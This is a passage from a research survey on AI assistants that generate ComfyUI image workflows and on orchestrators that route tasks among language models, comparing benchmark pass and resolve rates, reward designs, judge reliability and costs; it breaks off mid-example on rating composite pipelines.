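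In one example, a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The language model lists three forecasts, and the search adds a tool that finds a city's coordinates and another that works out the date, for five steps in total. The plan records only that coordinates are available, not which city they belong to, because the values are unknown until the tools run. During execution, a language model therefore adds a second coordinate lookup, for Nice, and a second date calculation, and a program checks that the rest of the plan is still valid. Another language model checks each forecast against the request.

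CGAP beat a standard tool-using agent by up to 28.9 points, winning all 15 comparisons across three language models and four benchmarks. Shrestha and colleagues also tested CGAP with a language model planning the steps instead, a test that is missing for HIVE. Scores fell by up to 16.8 points, though by less with GPT-5 mini. Formal planning can therefore help a good deal, but probably less as language models improve.

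These benchmarks used tools such as messaging and weather services, whose inputs have specific names. Chains of AI models would need equally specific descriptions. Without them, the search could again leave out a translator, and the English words might not be detected until the final check, after the chain had run. HIVE also needs this detail and relies on ready-made domain files for it. *Contract2Tool* (2026) notes that systems of this kind usually take the preconditions and effects as given, and studies how to learn them automatically from evidence about each tool.

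## ComfyUI assistants: pipelines that run and pipelines that do the job

HIVE and CGAP can check a plan only as well as the tools are described. In ComfyUI, an open-source program for making images and videos, users connect tools, called nodes, into a graph called a workflow. Every node comes with a description of the types of data it accepts and produces. Several research groups have built assistants that write workflows from a request, and most have tested them on the same 200 tasks. Some of the tests count both how many workflows run and how many do what the user asked, so we can measure the gap between the two.

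### A simple workflow

A workflow that makes a picture from a written description, or prompt, needs about seven nodes:

| Node | What it takes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Load model | the name of a model file | an image model, a text encoder and a decoder |
| Encode wanted text | text encoder, "a city street at night" | encoded text |
| Encode unwanted text | text encoder, "blurry" | encoded text |
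| Empty latent image | width and height | latent image |
| Sampler | image model, both encoded texts, latent image | latent image |
| Decode | latent image, decoder | finished image |
| Save | finished image | a file |

The sampler starts from noise and, guided by the two texts, gradually turns it into a latent image, which is a compressed version of the picture. The decoder then expands the latent image into pixels.

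ComfyUI won't run a workflow that connects the sampler straight to the last node, because that node accepts only finished images. But if someone swaps the two texts, the types still match, so the workflow runs without an error and steers the picture towards blur and away from a city street.

Most real workflows are larger. For *ComfyUI-R1*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,917 usable workflows from the internet, with 21 nodes on average. Their catalogue lists 7,238 node types. A planner has to pick the right few, set their options and supply every required input. A single missing decoder can stop the workflow.

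Node names also change. *ComfyGPT* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a node renamed from "Text Box" to "LayerUtility: TextBox". A language model that learned the old name would write a workflow that no longer runs. The file format adds to the difficulty, because ComfyUI stores workflows as long JSON files full of details that matter little to the plan. Even a correct workflow fails on a computer that lacks one of its nodes or model files.

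### ComfyBench

Xue, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *ComfyBench*, put together 200 tasks, documentation for 3,205 node types and 20 tutorial workflows. The tasks have three levels:

| Level | Tasks | What the assistant has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 100 | make small changes to one tutorial workflow | turn a red car green |
| Complex | 60 | combine several tutorial workflows | generate a city street, then double its resolution |
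| Creative | 40 | go beyond what the tutorials show | make a *Breaking Bad* poster with a title and a tagline |

A task counts towards the pass rate if the ComfyUI server runs the workflow and reports success. For the resolve rate, GPT-4o compares the output with the request and decides whether it meets every requirement. GPT-4o is told to tolerate poor quality and focus on whether the output matches the request, so a poor-quality image can still count as a success if it shows what the user asked for. For a video, it sees at most ten still frames and the frame rate, so it would have to judge a request for smoother motion largely from the frame rate.

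To check this judge against people, Xue and colleagues collected eight yes-or-no answers from human evaluators and eight from GPT-4o for each of 70 outputs, then compared the averages. The correlation was 0.76, so GPT-4o tended to approve the same outputs as people. But a correlation can't show whether the judge is too lenient. If GPT-4o's approval rate were 20 points higher than people's on every output, the correlation would be perfect and the resolve rate would still be too high.

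### ComfyAgent: starting from tutorials

GPT-4o couldn't write a single working workflow when it received only the task. ComfyAgent, which Xue and colleagues built alongside the benchmark, therefore starts from the tutorials. A planner picks a starting workflow and decides what to do next. It can retrieve similar workflows, have one agent merge two of them, or have another change the details. Another agent checks each new version. All the agents work with the workflow as short, Python-like code, which a program converts back to JSON. In a separate test with simple retrieval, switching from JSON to code raised GPT-4o's pass rate on complex tasks from 25% to 45%.

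With GPT-4o, ComfyAgent's pass rate was 56.0% and its resolve rate 32.5%. Of 200 workflows, 88 didn't run, 47 ran without doing the job, and 65 did the job. Xu, Wang and colleagues show how a workflow can run without doing the job. In one of their comparisons, the user wanted to blend two images, but ComfyAgent's workflow loaded the second image and never used it.

Much of ComfyAgent's success came from having examples to copy. Without retrieval, its resolve rate on vanilla tasks fell from 46% to 16%. GPT-4o with simple retrieval, without the team of agents, had a pass rate of 52.0%. Xue and colleagues give this simpler setup an overall resolve rate of 23.0%, but their figures for the three task levels add up to 57 tasks, or 28.5%. If 28.5% is right, ComfyAgent solved only eight more tasks while using three times as many tokens. However, removing the agent that merges workflows cut ComfyAgent's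 pass rate on complex tasks from 48.3% to 15.0%, though it slightly raised the rate on vanilla tasks, which need no merging.

ComfyAgent also doesn't check the images it generates. Xue and colleagues suggest that a model able to judge images could give the agents feedback on what to fix, and later systems have tried this.

### Training a model to write workflows

Xu, Wang and colleagues instead trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. ComfyUI-R1 first selects nodes, then explains its plan, then writes the code. After learning from examples, it practised by trial and error, with a program scoring each attempt. An attempt scored −1 if it had the wrong format, contained a loop, or used a node that wasn't on the list of candidates. Otherwise its score was

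(3 + r) ÷ 4,

where r is the share of the reference workflow's nodes that the model selected. A well-formed workflow with none of the right nodes therefore scored 0.75, and one with all of them scored 1. The training compares several attempts at the same request, so the last quarter of a point still matters when all of them are well formed. But the score doesn't depend on the image, or on whether the connections match the reference. The workflow with the swapped texts could get full marks.

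ComfyUI-R1 reports a pass rate of 67% on ComfyBench but no resolve rate. On the paper's own test, 97% of the workflows had real node names and no loops, but the F1 for matching the structure of the reference was only 0.51. A workflow can differ from the reference and still work, as with the plans in TaskBench and m&m's, but using real node names and avoiding loops is clearly much easier than doing the job.

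For ComfyGPT, Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to list the connections between nodes one by one. If the model writes a node name that doesn't exist, another agent searches a database of 6,362 nodes for similar names and picks a replacement. ComfyGPT passed 81.0% of ComfyBench tasks, but again no resolve rate was reported.

On FlowBench, Huang and colleagues' own benchmark, 86.0% of ComfyGPT's workflows ran, and 84.8% both ran and matched the instructions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw no images and used the names of the nodes to decide whether a workflow could do what the user wanted, so the true gap between running and doing the job may be larger than 1.2 percentage points.

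A planner can also raise its pass rate by leaving out steps. In *ComfyUI-Copilot*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had several models write workflows for 100 requests. GPT-4o had the highest pass rate, 92%, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But 83% of GPT-4o's workflows had fewer nodes than the reference workflow, and they averaged only 8 nodes, compared with 13 for Claude's. They included 65% of the reference nodes, while Claude's included 88%. If a user wants a picture at double resolution, a workflow that skips the enlargement has fewer connections that could be wrong.

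### ComfyMind: modules that already work

*ComfyMind* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a library of small workflows that people have already tested, each for one operation, such as making an image from text. The planner reads a plain description of each workflow and chooses which to use. A program fills in the prompt and the files, and a language model may adjust settings such as the resolution. The nodes and their connections stay the same, so the language model never connects them.

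One ComfyBench task is to remove a train from a photograph of a mountain stream and then turn the photograph into a watercolour. ComfyMind's planner proposes a sequence of modules but runs only the first. Another model describes the resulting image, and the planner uses that description to plan the remaining steps. An evaluator then inspects the finished watercolour. If the evaluator rejects it, the planner receives the reason and tries another module for that step, starting from the photograph with the train already removed. If no module works, the planner goes back a step and tries another way to remove the train. Guo and colleagues call this a tree search, because each choice of module opens a new branch.

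Every one of ComfyMind's workflows ran, and they did the job in 83.0% of tasks. The pass rate stayed at 100% when the researchers removed the tree search or the feedback, but the resolve rate fell a long way:

| Version | Pass | Resolve, vanilla | Resolve, complex | Resolve, creative | Resolve, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 92.0% | 85.0% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Without tree search | 100% | 86.0% | 43.4% | 50.0% | 66.0% |
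| Without feedback | 100% | 68.0% | 55.0% | 17.5% | 54.5% |

The modules keep the pass rate high because the planner can't connect two nodes wrongly. But they can't ensure that the planner picks suitable modules, or that the image model inside a module is good enough. For example, the *Breaking Bad* workflow may run without errors and still misspell the tagline. Such failures show up only in the output, which is presumably why feedback made the most difference on creative tasks.

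However, some of the gain from feedback may not be real. ComfyMind's evaluator uses an assessment method taken from ComfyAgent's developers, who also designed the benchmark's judge. Suppose the evaluator and the judge wrongly approve the same 10% of bad outputs. A system that makes one attempt then gets undeserved credit on 10% of the tasks it can't do. A system that makes up to four attempts, stopping when its evaluator approves, gets undeserved credit on 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of those tasks if the attempts are independent. Human ratings could show how much of the gain is real, but Guo and colleagues report none for this test.

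ComfyMind also can't handle a request that needs an operation outside its library until someone adds a module. Some of the modules come from ComfyBench's tutorials, and these suit the benchmark's vanilla tasks particularly well. ComfyMind is designed to finish the task rather than write one complete workflow file, so someone who wants a graph to edit and reuse may be better off with an assistant that connects the nodes itself.

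### ComfySearch: checking each change

*ComfySearch* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model do the wiring again but checks every change before it takes effect. The model, which also has 7 billion parameters, makes one small edit at a time, such as adding a node or a connection. A program checks that the node exists, its settings are allowed, the data types match and the graph has no loops. If the edit fails, the program reports the error and the model tries again. The program doesn't run the image models, because running them after each edit would take far too long.

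Adding these checks helped most on the 60 complex tasks, where the number of workflows that ran rose from about 40 to 53 and the number that did the job rose from 23 to 44. The number that ran without doing the job fell from 17 to 9. This drop is surprising, since the program checks only whether the workflow is valid. Perhaps the model without checks sometimes produced a valid workflow that had lost an important part.

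Similar checks in m&m's didn't improve the choice of tools, but they ran only after the model had written the whole plan. ComfySearch repairs an edit before anything else depends on it, and its training examples show how to respond to the checker. Either difference could explain ComfySearch's better result.

ComfySearch can also try more than one continuation when the model is unsure what to do next. It measures uncertainty as a number H between 0 and 1, where 1 means that all the options look equally likely. From the change in H since the previous step, ΔH, it calculates

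P = σ(0.5 + 0.2 × ΔH),

and starts a second version of the workflow if P is above 0.5. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 for an input of 0. But ΔH can't be lower than −1, so the input is always at least 0.3 and P at least 0.57. With these published settings, the rule would start a second version at every step, however confident the model was. Only the limit on the total number of attempts would then restrain it. The full system still did better than the one with checks alone, solving about ten more of the 200 tasks.

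In total, 185 of ComfySearch's workflows ran and 143 did the job. The 15 that failed to run are a reminder that the checker doesn't catch everything, or that the model sometimes doesn't finish. The table compares the systems on all 200 tasks:

| System | Language model | Pass | Resolve | Share of running workflows that did the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComfyAgent | GPT-4o | 56.0% | 32.5% | 58% |
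| ComfyUI-R1 | own, 7 billion parameters | 67% | not reported | – |
| ComfyGPT | own, 14 billion, with GPT-4o | 81.0% | not reported | – |
| ComfyMind | GPT-4o | 100% | 83.0% | 83% |
| ComfySearch | own, 7 billion parameters | 92.5% | 71.5% | 77% |

Su and colleagues present ComfySearch as better than ComfyMind, for which they list a resolve rate of 64.0% with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, as the planner. But Guo and colleagues got 83.0% for ComfyMind with GPT-4o and 78.5% with DeepSeek-V3. ComfySearch comes fairly close to those rates with a much smaller model. It also used about 34,000 tokens on 20 tasks that both systems solved, compared with about 157,000 for ComfyMind.

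To build ComfySearch's training set, Su and colleagues ran candidate workflows and kept those whose output GPT-4o approved. GPT-4o also judged the benchmark, so ComfySearch may have learned from some of the same kinds of output that the judge wrongly accepts.

The creative tasks are the clearest example of how poorly a pass rate can measure whether workflows do the job. ComfySearch had its highest pass rate on these tasks, 95.0%, but its lowest resolve rate, 42.5%. Of the 38 workflows that ran, 21 didn't do the job.

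### Lower scores with human judges

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Centric Agents for Workflow Generation in ComfyUI*, had people judge the outputs. Their agent learned from 882 community workflows. For each one, a language model inferred the strategy behind it and a request it might answer. The researchers then trained a model to turn a request into a strategy, and the strategy into an outline of the workflow. GPT-5 refines the outline and fills in the settings.

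On 30 test requests from the same collection, the agent had a pass rate of 86.9% and a resolve rate of 61.1%. Each figure is an average of the rates for three groups of different sizes. The counts appear to be 26 workflows that ran and 18 that did the job. On ComfyBench, the agent's rates were 50.0% and 25.0%, far below those of ComfyMind and ComfySearch.

The figures aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used 20 ComfyBench tasks, all from the complex and creative levels. But the harder levels explain only a small part of the difference. On all 100 tasks at those levels, ComfySearch had a pass rate of 93% and a resolve rate of 63%, and ComfyMind had 100% and 74%. Chance doesn't explain the whole difference either, because five successes in 20 are compatible with a true resolve rate of about 9% to 49%, which is still below 63%.

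Stricter judging could explain some of the lower resolve rate, but not the lower pass rate, since no one has to judge whether a workflow crashed. So the agent probably had more trouble turning these tasks into working graphs. Li and colleagues note that it tends to replace rare nodes with common ones, which can break a workflow. It may also have chosen nodes that weren't installed on the test computer. Unfamiliar requests alone are a less convincing explanation, because on the researchers' own test the agent passed nine of the ten requests that resembled nothing in its training data.

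ComfyAgent is the only one of these systems that both teams tested. On the complex and creative tasks, its original version with GPT-4o had a pass rate of 45% and a resolve rate of 19%. Li and colleagues ran it with GPT-5 on their 20 tasks and got rates of 35.0% and 20.0%. The similar resolve rates suggest that the human judges weren't drastically stricter than GPT-4o, unless the newer planner's greater skill offset their strictness. Li and colleagues didn't run ComfyMind or ComfySearch, so nobody knows how those two would do with human judges.

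In the 20-task test, the new agent had the best pass rate. Ten of its workflows ran, compared with eight from GPT-5 with simple retrieval, but each system produced five that did the job.

The same test shows that judging a workflow without looking at its output can be misleading. A language model rated how well each workflow fitted its task, and gave the new agent 85.0% on the ComfyBench sample. People who saw the outputs accepted 25%. On 30 FlowBench tasks, the model's rating was 93.4% and people accepted 36.7%. The ratings are average scores and the acceptance figures are shares of tasks, so they needn't match exactly, but the gap is very large. It also casts doubt on ComfyGPT's 84.8% for matching instructions, which came from a similar kind of judgement. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 gave their agent almost the same rating on their own test set. That makes bias in a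 single judge less likely, but neither model received the pictures, so neither could detect errors such as a misspelt tagline.

### What users accept

ComfyUI-Copilot, released in February 2025, is an assistant for ComfyUI users. By late May it had answered more than 85,000 queries from 19,000 people in 22 countries. A user describes a task, and the assistant shows three workflows, mostly from a collection of about 9,000. It can also recommend single nodes, explain their settings, and give installation instructions if a workflow needs nodes the user doesn't have.

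Xu, Yang and colleagues report that users accepted 65.4% of recommended nodes and 85.9% of proposed workflows. Clicking "Accept" loads a workflow onto the canvas, but the user hasn't run it yet and may lack some of its nodes. Many people probably accept a workflow just to take a closer look at it. The acceptance rate is the same whether they then delete it, spend an hour repairing it, or get the picture they wanted.

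The developers don't explain how they counted, either. If the 85.9% is the share of requests for which the user accepted any of the three workflows, then each suggestion had only about a 29% chance of acceptance. If it excludes people who clicked nothing, it could be high because dissatisfied users closed the window.

In the developers' own test, the assistant's top three suggestions included the right workflow for about 90% of 130 requests. The developers wrote those requests by rephrasing the descriptions of workflows in the collection, so a suitable workflow always existed, which may not be true for real users' requests. They also didn't run the suggested workflows as part of the test.

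Acceptance shows that people found a suggestion plausible enough to try, which matters for a tool that newcomers might otherwise give up on. But, as with ChainBuddy, a beginner may accept a workflow without noticing what is missing from it. The developers could get closer to a resolve rate by counting how often users run an accepted workflow and keep the result.

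## ToolOrchestra and its successors: choosing the next model after seeing the last result

ComfyMind ran one module, then used the resulting image to plan the remaining steps. An orchestrator plans this way throughout the task, calling one model or tool at a time and using each result to choose the next step, so the full pipeline isn't settled until the task ends. If speech recognition returns a garbled transcript, an orchestrator can clean up the recording and transcribe it again, while a fixed plan would pass the garbled text to the translator.

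The language models in m&m's did worse when they chose one step at a time than when they planned everything at once, but they had only a prompt to guide them. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose one step at a time. Their Orchestrator-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and several of the models it calls are much stronger.

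### Up to 50 turns

In each turn, Orchestrator-8B generates its reasoning, calls a tool or another model, and receives the result. The next turn starts with the full history so far. Orchestrator-8B can search the web or a local collection of documents, run code, and send questions to other language models, including GPT-5 and models that specialise in maths or programming. A run has at most 50 turns.

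HuggingGPT chose models by their download counts and their developers' descriptions. In ToolOrchestra, each language model attempts ten training tasks, and a second language model uses those attempts to describe the first one's strengths and weaknesses. The description of Qwen3-32B, for example, mentions strength in biology but mistakes in chemical names. Ten tasks is a small sample, but it gives the orchestrator some evidence of what each model can do, which many model cards don't provide.

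### How a run earns its reward

Like ComfyUI-R1, Orchestrator-8B learned by trial and error, with several scored runs at each task. A run with a wrong answer scored 0. A run with a right answer scored

R = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … ,

where each m is a measurement of the run and each p is a weight between 0 and 1 that shows how much the user cares about it. The measurements are the number of calls to each tool, whether the answer was right, the cost and the time taken. Cost and time count as negative numbers, so that less is better. The program first rescales each measurement so that the lowest value among the runs becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

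Suppose a user wants a right answer at a low cost and prefers local search. These three things get a weight of 1, and everything else gets 0. Runs A and B find the right answer, and run C doesn't:

| Run | Local searches | Cost | Rescaled searches | Rescaled cost | Right answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 22 cents | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 7 cents | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.5 |
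| C | 4 | 2 cents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Run C cost the least and searched locally the most, but its reward is zero because its answer was wrong. Training makes runs with rewards above the group's average, here 1.17, more likely and runs with rewards below it less likely. Run A therefore becomes slightly less likely even though its answer was right. This is how training pushes the orchestrator towards cheaper solutions.

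The weights can express a preference but not a ban. In one of the paper's examples, an employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services as much as possible. Local search and two open models that the company can host get a weight of 1, and everything else, including OpenAI's o3, gets 0. A correct run that used only o3 would get no reward, but a run that made many of the preferred calls would lose no reward for also sending a confidential file to o3. Removing the forbidden models before the run, as HIVE does, would be safer for a rule like this.

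### Scores, costs and favourite models

Su and colleagues used three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard questions from many academic fields, FRAMES has questions that each require 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. The costs below are averages per question for HLE and FRAMES:

| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
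|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 23.4 | 66.3 | – | 6.2 cents |
| GPT-5 with search and code | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5, can also call other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.1, same | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, same | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B, same | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |

Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5 with search and code tools by 2.0 to 2.5 points on each benchmark, at about 30% of the cost. Its lead on τ²-Bench is doubtful because OpenAI reported a score of 84.2 for GPT-5, which Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

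Most of the small model's success came from having strong models to call. Qwen3-8B scored 4.7 on HLE with only search and code, and 30.6 when it could also call other language models. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds.

When Su and colleagues replaced the models Orchestrator-8B could call with a largely unfamiliar set that didn't include GPT-5, its HLE score fell to 22.0. The orchestrator couldn't make up for the loss of GPT-5, but it still did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.1, one of the new models, which had scored 19.8 on its own with search and code at more than twice the cost.

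GPT-5 did much worse when it could delegate. Its HLE score was even lower than when it had no tools at all. The average number of calls per task suggests why:

| Orchestrator | To GPT-5 | To GPT-5-mini | To other language models | To search and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
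| Orchestrator-8B | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

GPT-5 delegated most of its work to GPT-5-mini. Llama 3.3 70B made 4.8 of its 6.6 calls, on average, to another copy of itself, and Claude and Qwen3-8B relied on GPT-5. In a pilot study, Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 in 73% of cases, and GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini in 98%, even though the prompt asked for the best results at the lowest cost. A weak model that always calls GPT-5 spends too much but usually gets a better answer than it could produce itself, whereas delegating made GPT-5's answers worse.

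The best model overall isn't always the right one to call, either. *SciOrch* (2026) trained an orchestrator for scientific questions with images, and in three of nine disciplines the orchestrator most often called a model other than the one that scored highest alone. A model that is weaker on whole questions may still be better at one part, such as reading a figure.

### What three later systems change

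Orchestrator-8B picks from a fixed list of tools and models. In *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator creates a new helper, or sub-agent, for each subtask. The orchestrator writes the helper's instruction, selects the relevant information from earlier steps, and chooses the helper's tools and language model. A helper that translates a transcript might get the text and a list of the speakers' names, but not the record of failed downloads.

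With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, AOrchestra solved 80.0% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require research and tools. OpenHands, a widely used agent platform, solved 66.1% with the same model. Ruan and colleagues also varied what the helpers were told on a sample of 50 tasks. Judging from the rates for each difficulty level, AOrchestra solved 46 when it chose which information to pass on, and 42 both when it passed on everything and when it passed on only the instruction. This supports selecting the information, but a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

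*MAESTRO* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator to choose a model and a skill as a pair. A skill is a reusable procedure for one kind of problem, such as reading a chart or counting objects. The orchestrator has 4 billion parameters and combines five small models with five skills over at most four turns. After training, it averaged 70.1% on ten benchmarks of questions about images, slightly above GPT-5's 69.3%. Accuracy fell by 12.1 points without the other models but by only 2.7 without the skills. Before training, the orchestrator scored 52.7%, below the 54.7% for answering directly without help.

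E³-Orch (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) plans a few steps at a time. It sets a milestone, draws a graph of the subtasks needed to reach it, runs independent subtasks in parallel, and uses the results to set the next milestone. For a dubbing request, the first milestone might be a reliable English transcript, and the second might be the French, German and Spanish audio, with a separate branch for each language.

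This approach scored highest on all seven benchmarks tested, beating the next best system by 0.7 to 3.8 points. On GAIA, with GPT-5-mini doing the subtasks, E³-Orch scored 45.7%. A trained system that plans the whole workflow in advance scored 43.1%, and one that chooses one subtask at a time scored 42.4%. The gap that m&m's found between these two kinds of planner seems to be small once both are trained.

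Changing the plan during the task also helped in two other 2026 papers. In *AgentOrch* (2026), all eight language models improved when they could revise a complete workflow after seeing how it ran. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) compared a fixed pipeline with an adaptive orchestrator on visual puzzles. The orchestrator was 5 to 10 points more accurate when both made the same number of solution attempts.

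E³-Orch also changes how the orchestrator learns. ToolOrchestra gives one reward to a whole run, so a good decision early in a failed run gets the same reward as the mistake that caused the failure. Liu and colleagues return to a point in the run, make a different decision there, and continue from it. The reward for a decision depends on how many continuations were tried and how many succeeded. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, while four in four earn 0.996, because a single success could be luck. When a small model did the subtasks, replacing these branching runs with ordinary ones lowered the average score on research tasks from 14.2% to 10.0%.

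### A team against one strong model

All of these systems add hand-offs, and each one costs money and can lose information. A single strong model with good tools might do just as well. Comparing the two fairly requires giving them similar budgets, which many papers don't do. AOrchestra's results on GAIA show how much this matters:

| System | Model doing the subtasks | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
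|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1% | $0.07 |
| Single agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.9% | $0.19 |
| AOrchestra | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |
| AOrchestra | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9% | $0.14 |

With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra solved 80.0% of tasks, far more than the single agent, but cost 11 times as much. Three attempts by the single agent would cost about $0.21, and at least one of them was right for 66.1% of tasks. Even if the right attempt were always chosen, three attempts would therefore solve fewer tasks than AOrchestra.

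The same calculation is less favourable to AOrchestra with DeepSeek. Three single attempts would cost about $0.08 and included at least one right answer for 71.5% of tasks, while AOrchestra cost $0.14 and solved fewer. However, solving 71.5% of tasks this way would require picking out the right attempt every time, which isn't always possible.

AOrchestra with DeepSeek was both cheaper and more accurate than a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, which is better evidence for orchestration. But the single agent was very simple. OpenHands solved 63.6% of tasks with DeepSeek, so the gap would be much smaller with a better single agent.

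In another study, *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a team run by a trained orchestrator scored 51.5. The best single model scored 42.4 after revising its answer three times to use about as many tokens. That model, Gemma 4 12B, is fairly small.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 as the manager of a team of weaker models, without matching budgets. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 across eight kinds of task in this role, while the best of the weaker models averaged 24.4 alone. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 working alone, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 needed the team. SwarmBench's rules stop the manager from using tools or answering by itself.

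Evidence from stronger models is less favourable to teams. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair in which one agent planned and the other carried out the plan. With the weaker of two language models, the pair did slightly better but cost 43% more. With the stronger one, the single agent scored 78.7% and the pair 78.8%, and the single agent was cheaper.

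*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed workflows in which copies of the same model criticise, compare or debate answers. Averaged across five models, the largest gain on any benchmark was 4.6 points over a single call with a well-tuned prompt. The workflows used roughly two to four times as many tokens as a plain single call. They didn't help more on harder questions, and their effect varied a lot between models. But these workflows can't choose a different specialist for each step, so the results are weak evidence about systems such as Maestro.

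One reason to use a team of agents is that a task can involve more text than a single agent can keep in view. *OrchBench* (2026) simulated tasks with different limits on that text. When the limit was 16,000 tokens, the team's quality score was 0.302 higher than the single agent's. At 128,000 tokens the difference was only 0.007, and the single agent did better in 82% of cases. The team kept a clear advantage only on problems with 100 subtasks, which were still too long for one agent and are far larger than a dubbing chain with three or four steps.

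A team of models can also do work that a single model could do but doesn't. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied GPT-5.5 on questions about data. Alone, the model often answered without looking anything up. When forced to look something up first, it usually made one quick check and stopped. On one benchmark, 5% of these forced runs used the web, compared with 98% of the orchestrated runs. The orchestrated agent made 4 to 16 times as many model calls as the ordinary single agent. A single model that investigated properly without being told to would remove much of the team's advantage.

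These results suggest that a team of language models is worth its cost mainly when a single model is too weak, fills its context window or stops too early. The argument for a single model is weaker when the task needs several kinds of output. GPT-5 can't produce spoken French by writing text, although a single speech model might replace the whole chain.

Where a system uses its strongest model matters too. When Ruan and colleagues replaced the Gemini orchestrator with Qwen3-8B but kept Gemini for the subtasks, the score fell from 80.0% to 57.0%. Training Qwen3-8B raised it to 68.5%. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) similarly found that, on phone tasks, using a cheap model for every agent except the one that made the decisions caused no significant loss. These results make it less likely that a small orchestrator is enough for every task, even after training.

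Training also may not carry over to new models. *ORACLE* (2026) tested a published router, which is a small model trained to choose which language model gets each task. With a different set of models to choose from, the router scored 5.1 points below the best single model in that set.

### Orchestration as a product

Large AI companies now sell orchestration. Liu and colleagues mention agent teams in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the Agent Swarm in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. These products show that the companies see a use for teams, but not that a team beats a single model at the same cost. In SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time by running helpers in parallel. Overall, the models were weakest at combining the helpers' results.

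Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two commercial orchestrators. Fugu sends each input to one language model, while Fugu-Ultra can build a workflow from several. Sakana AI reports that they beat publicly available models and perform about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which the orchestrators can call. The scores for the other models come from their developers. The main comparison also doesn't hold cost equal, so it doesn't show whether one of those models could do as well with Fugu-Ultra's budget.

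### No complete plan to inspect

Bel Esprit and the ComfyUI assistants can show the user a graph before anything runs, but ToolOrchestra can show only the list of tools it might use. With ToolOrchestra, someone who wants a clip dubbed can't check beforehand that the pipeline includes translation, and doesn't know what the job will cost or which companies' models will receive the recording.

Fugu shows the user even less, because it looks like a single model. It uses internal numerical scores to choose a model before writing any text, which saves time but leaves no written reason for the choice. The user can still exclude particular models or providers in advance.

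The same request may also lead to different sequences of model calls. An orchestrator might dub a clip with one speech recogniser today but call a second tomorrow if the first returns a slightly worse transcript. Even if it always responded to the same information in the same way, the sequence could vary because web pages and other models' answers can change. This flexibility is useful when something goes wrong, but it makes failures harder to reproduce and the system harder to test. An engineer can measure each step's success rate in a fixed dubbing chain and replace the weakest model, but an orchestrator's steps may differ from clip to clip.

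Users may lose less protection than this suggests. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans almost as often as correct ones, and intervening during the run helped them more than editing the plan. A program can also check each call before it runs, for example to enforce a spending limit or block a forbidden model. But it can't confirm that the finished pipeline will contain every necessary step, because the later steps haven't been chosen yet.

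E³-Orch offers a possible compromise because it draws a small graph for each milestone before running it, and an assistant could show the user that graph for approval. For the dubbing request, the user would see the three language branches after the transcript was ready but before any translation began. Liu and colleagues tested the system on benchmarks, not with people, so we don't know whether users would notice a missing translator at that point, or how many approval requests they would read before approving the rest unread.

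## Rating composite models: the best model for each step and the best whole

HuggingGPT and HIVE choose a model for each step separately, HuggingGPT with its download ranking and HIVE with its catalogue. An engineer building a fixed dubbing chain could do the same by testing several models for each step and keeping the most accurate one. The product rule supports this, because raising any step's success rate raises the whole chain's. But the rule assumes that a model's success rate stays the same whichever model comes before it.

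Here is an invented example in which it doesn't. Recogniser A transcribes 95 of 100 clips correctly, and recogniser B only 90. A's errors are real words in the wrong place, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", and no translator can detect them. B's errors are misspellings, such as "fiffteen". Translator X gets 96% of correct transcripts right but copies misspelt words unchanged. Translator Y gets only 94% of correct transcripts right, but it also correctly translates eight of B's ten misspelt ones. The table shows how many of the 100 clips end up with a correct translation:

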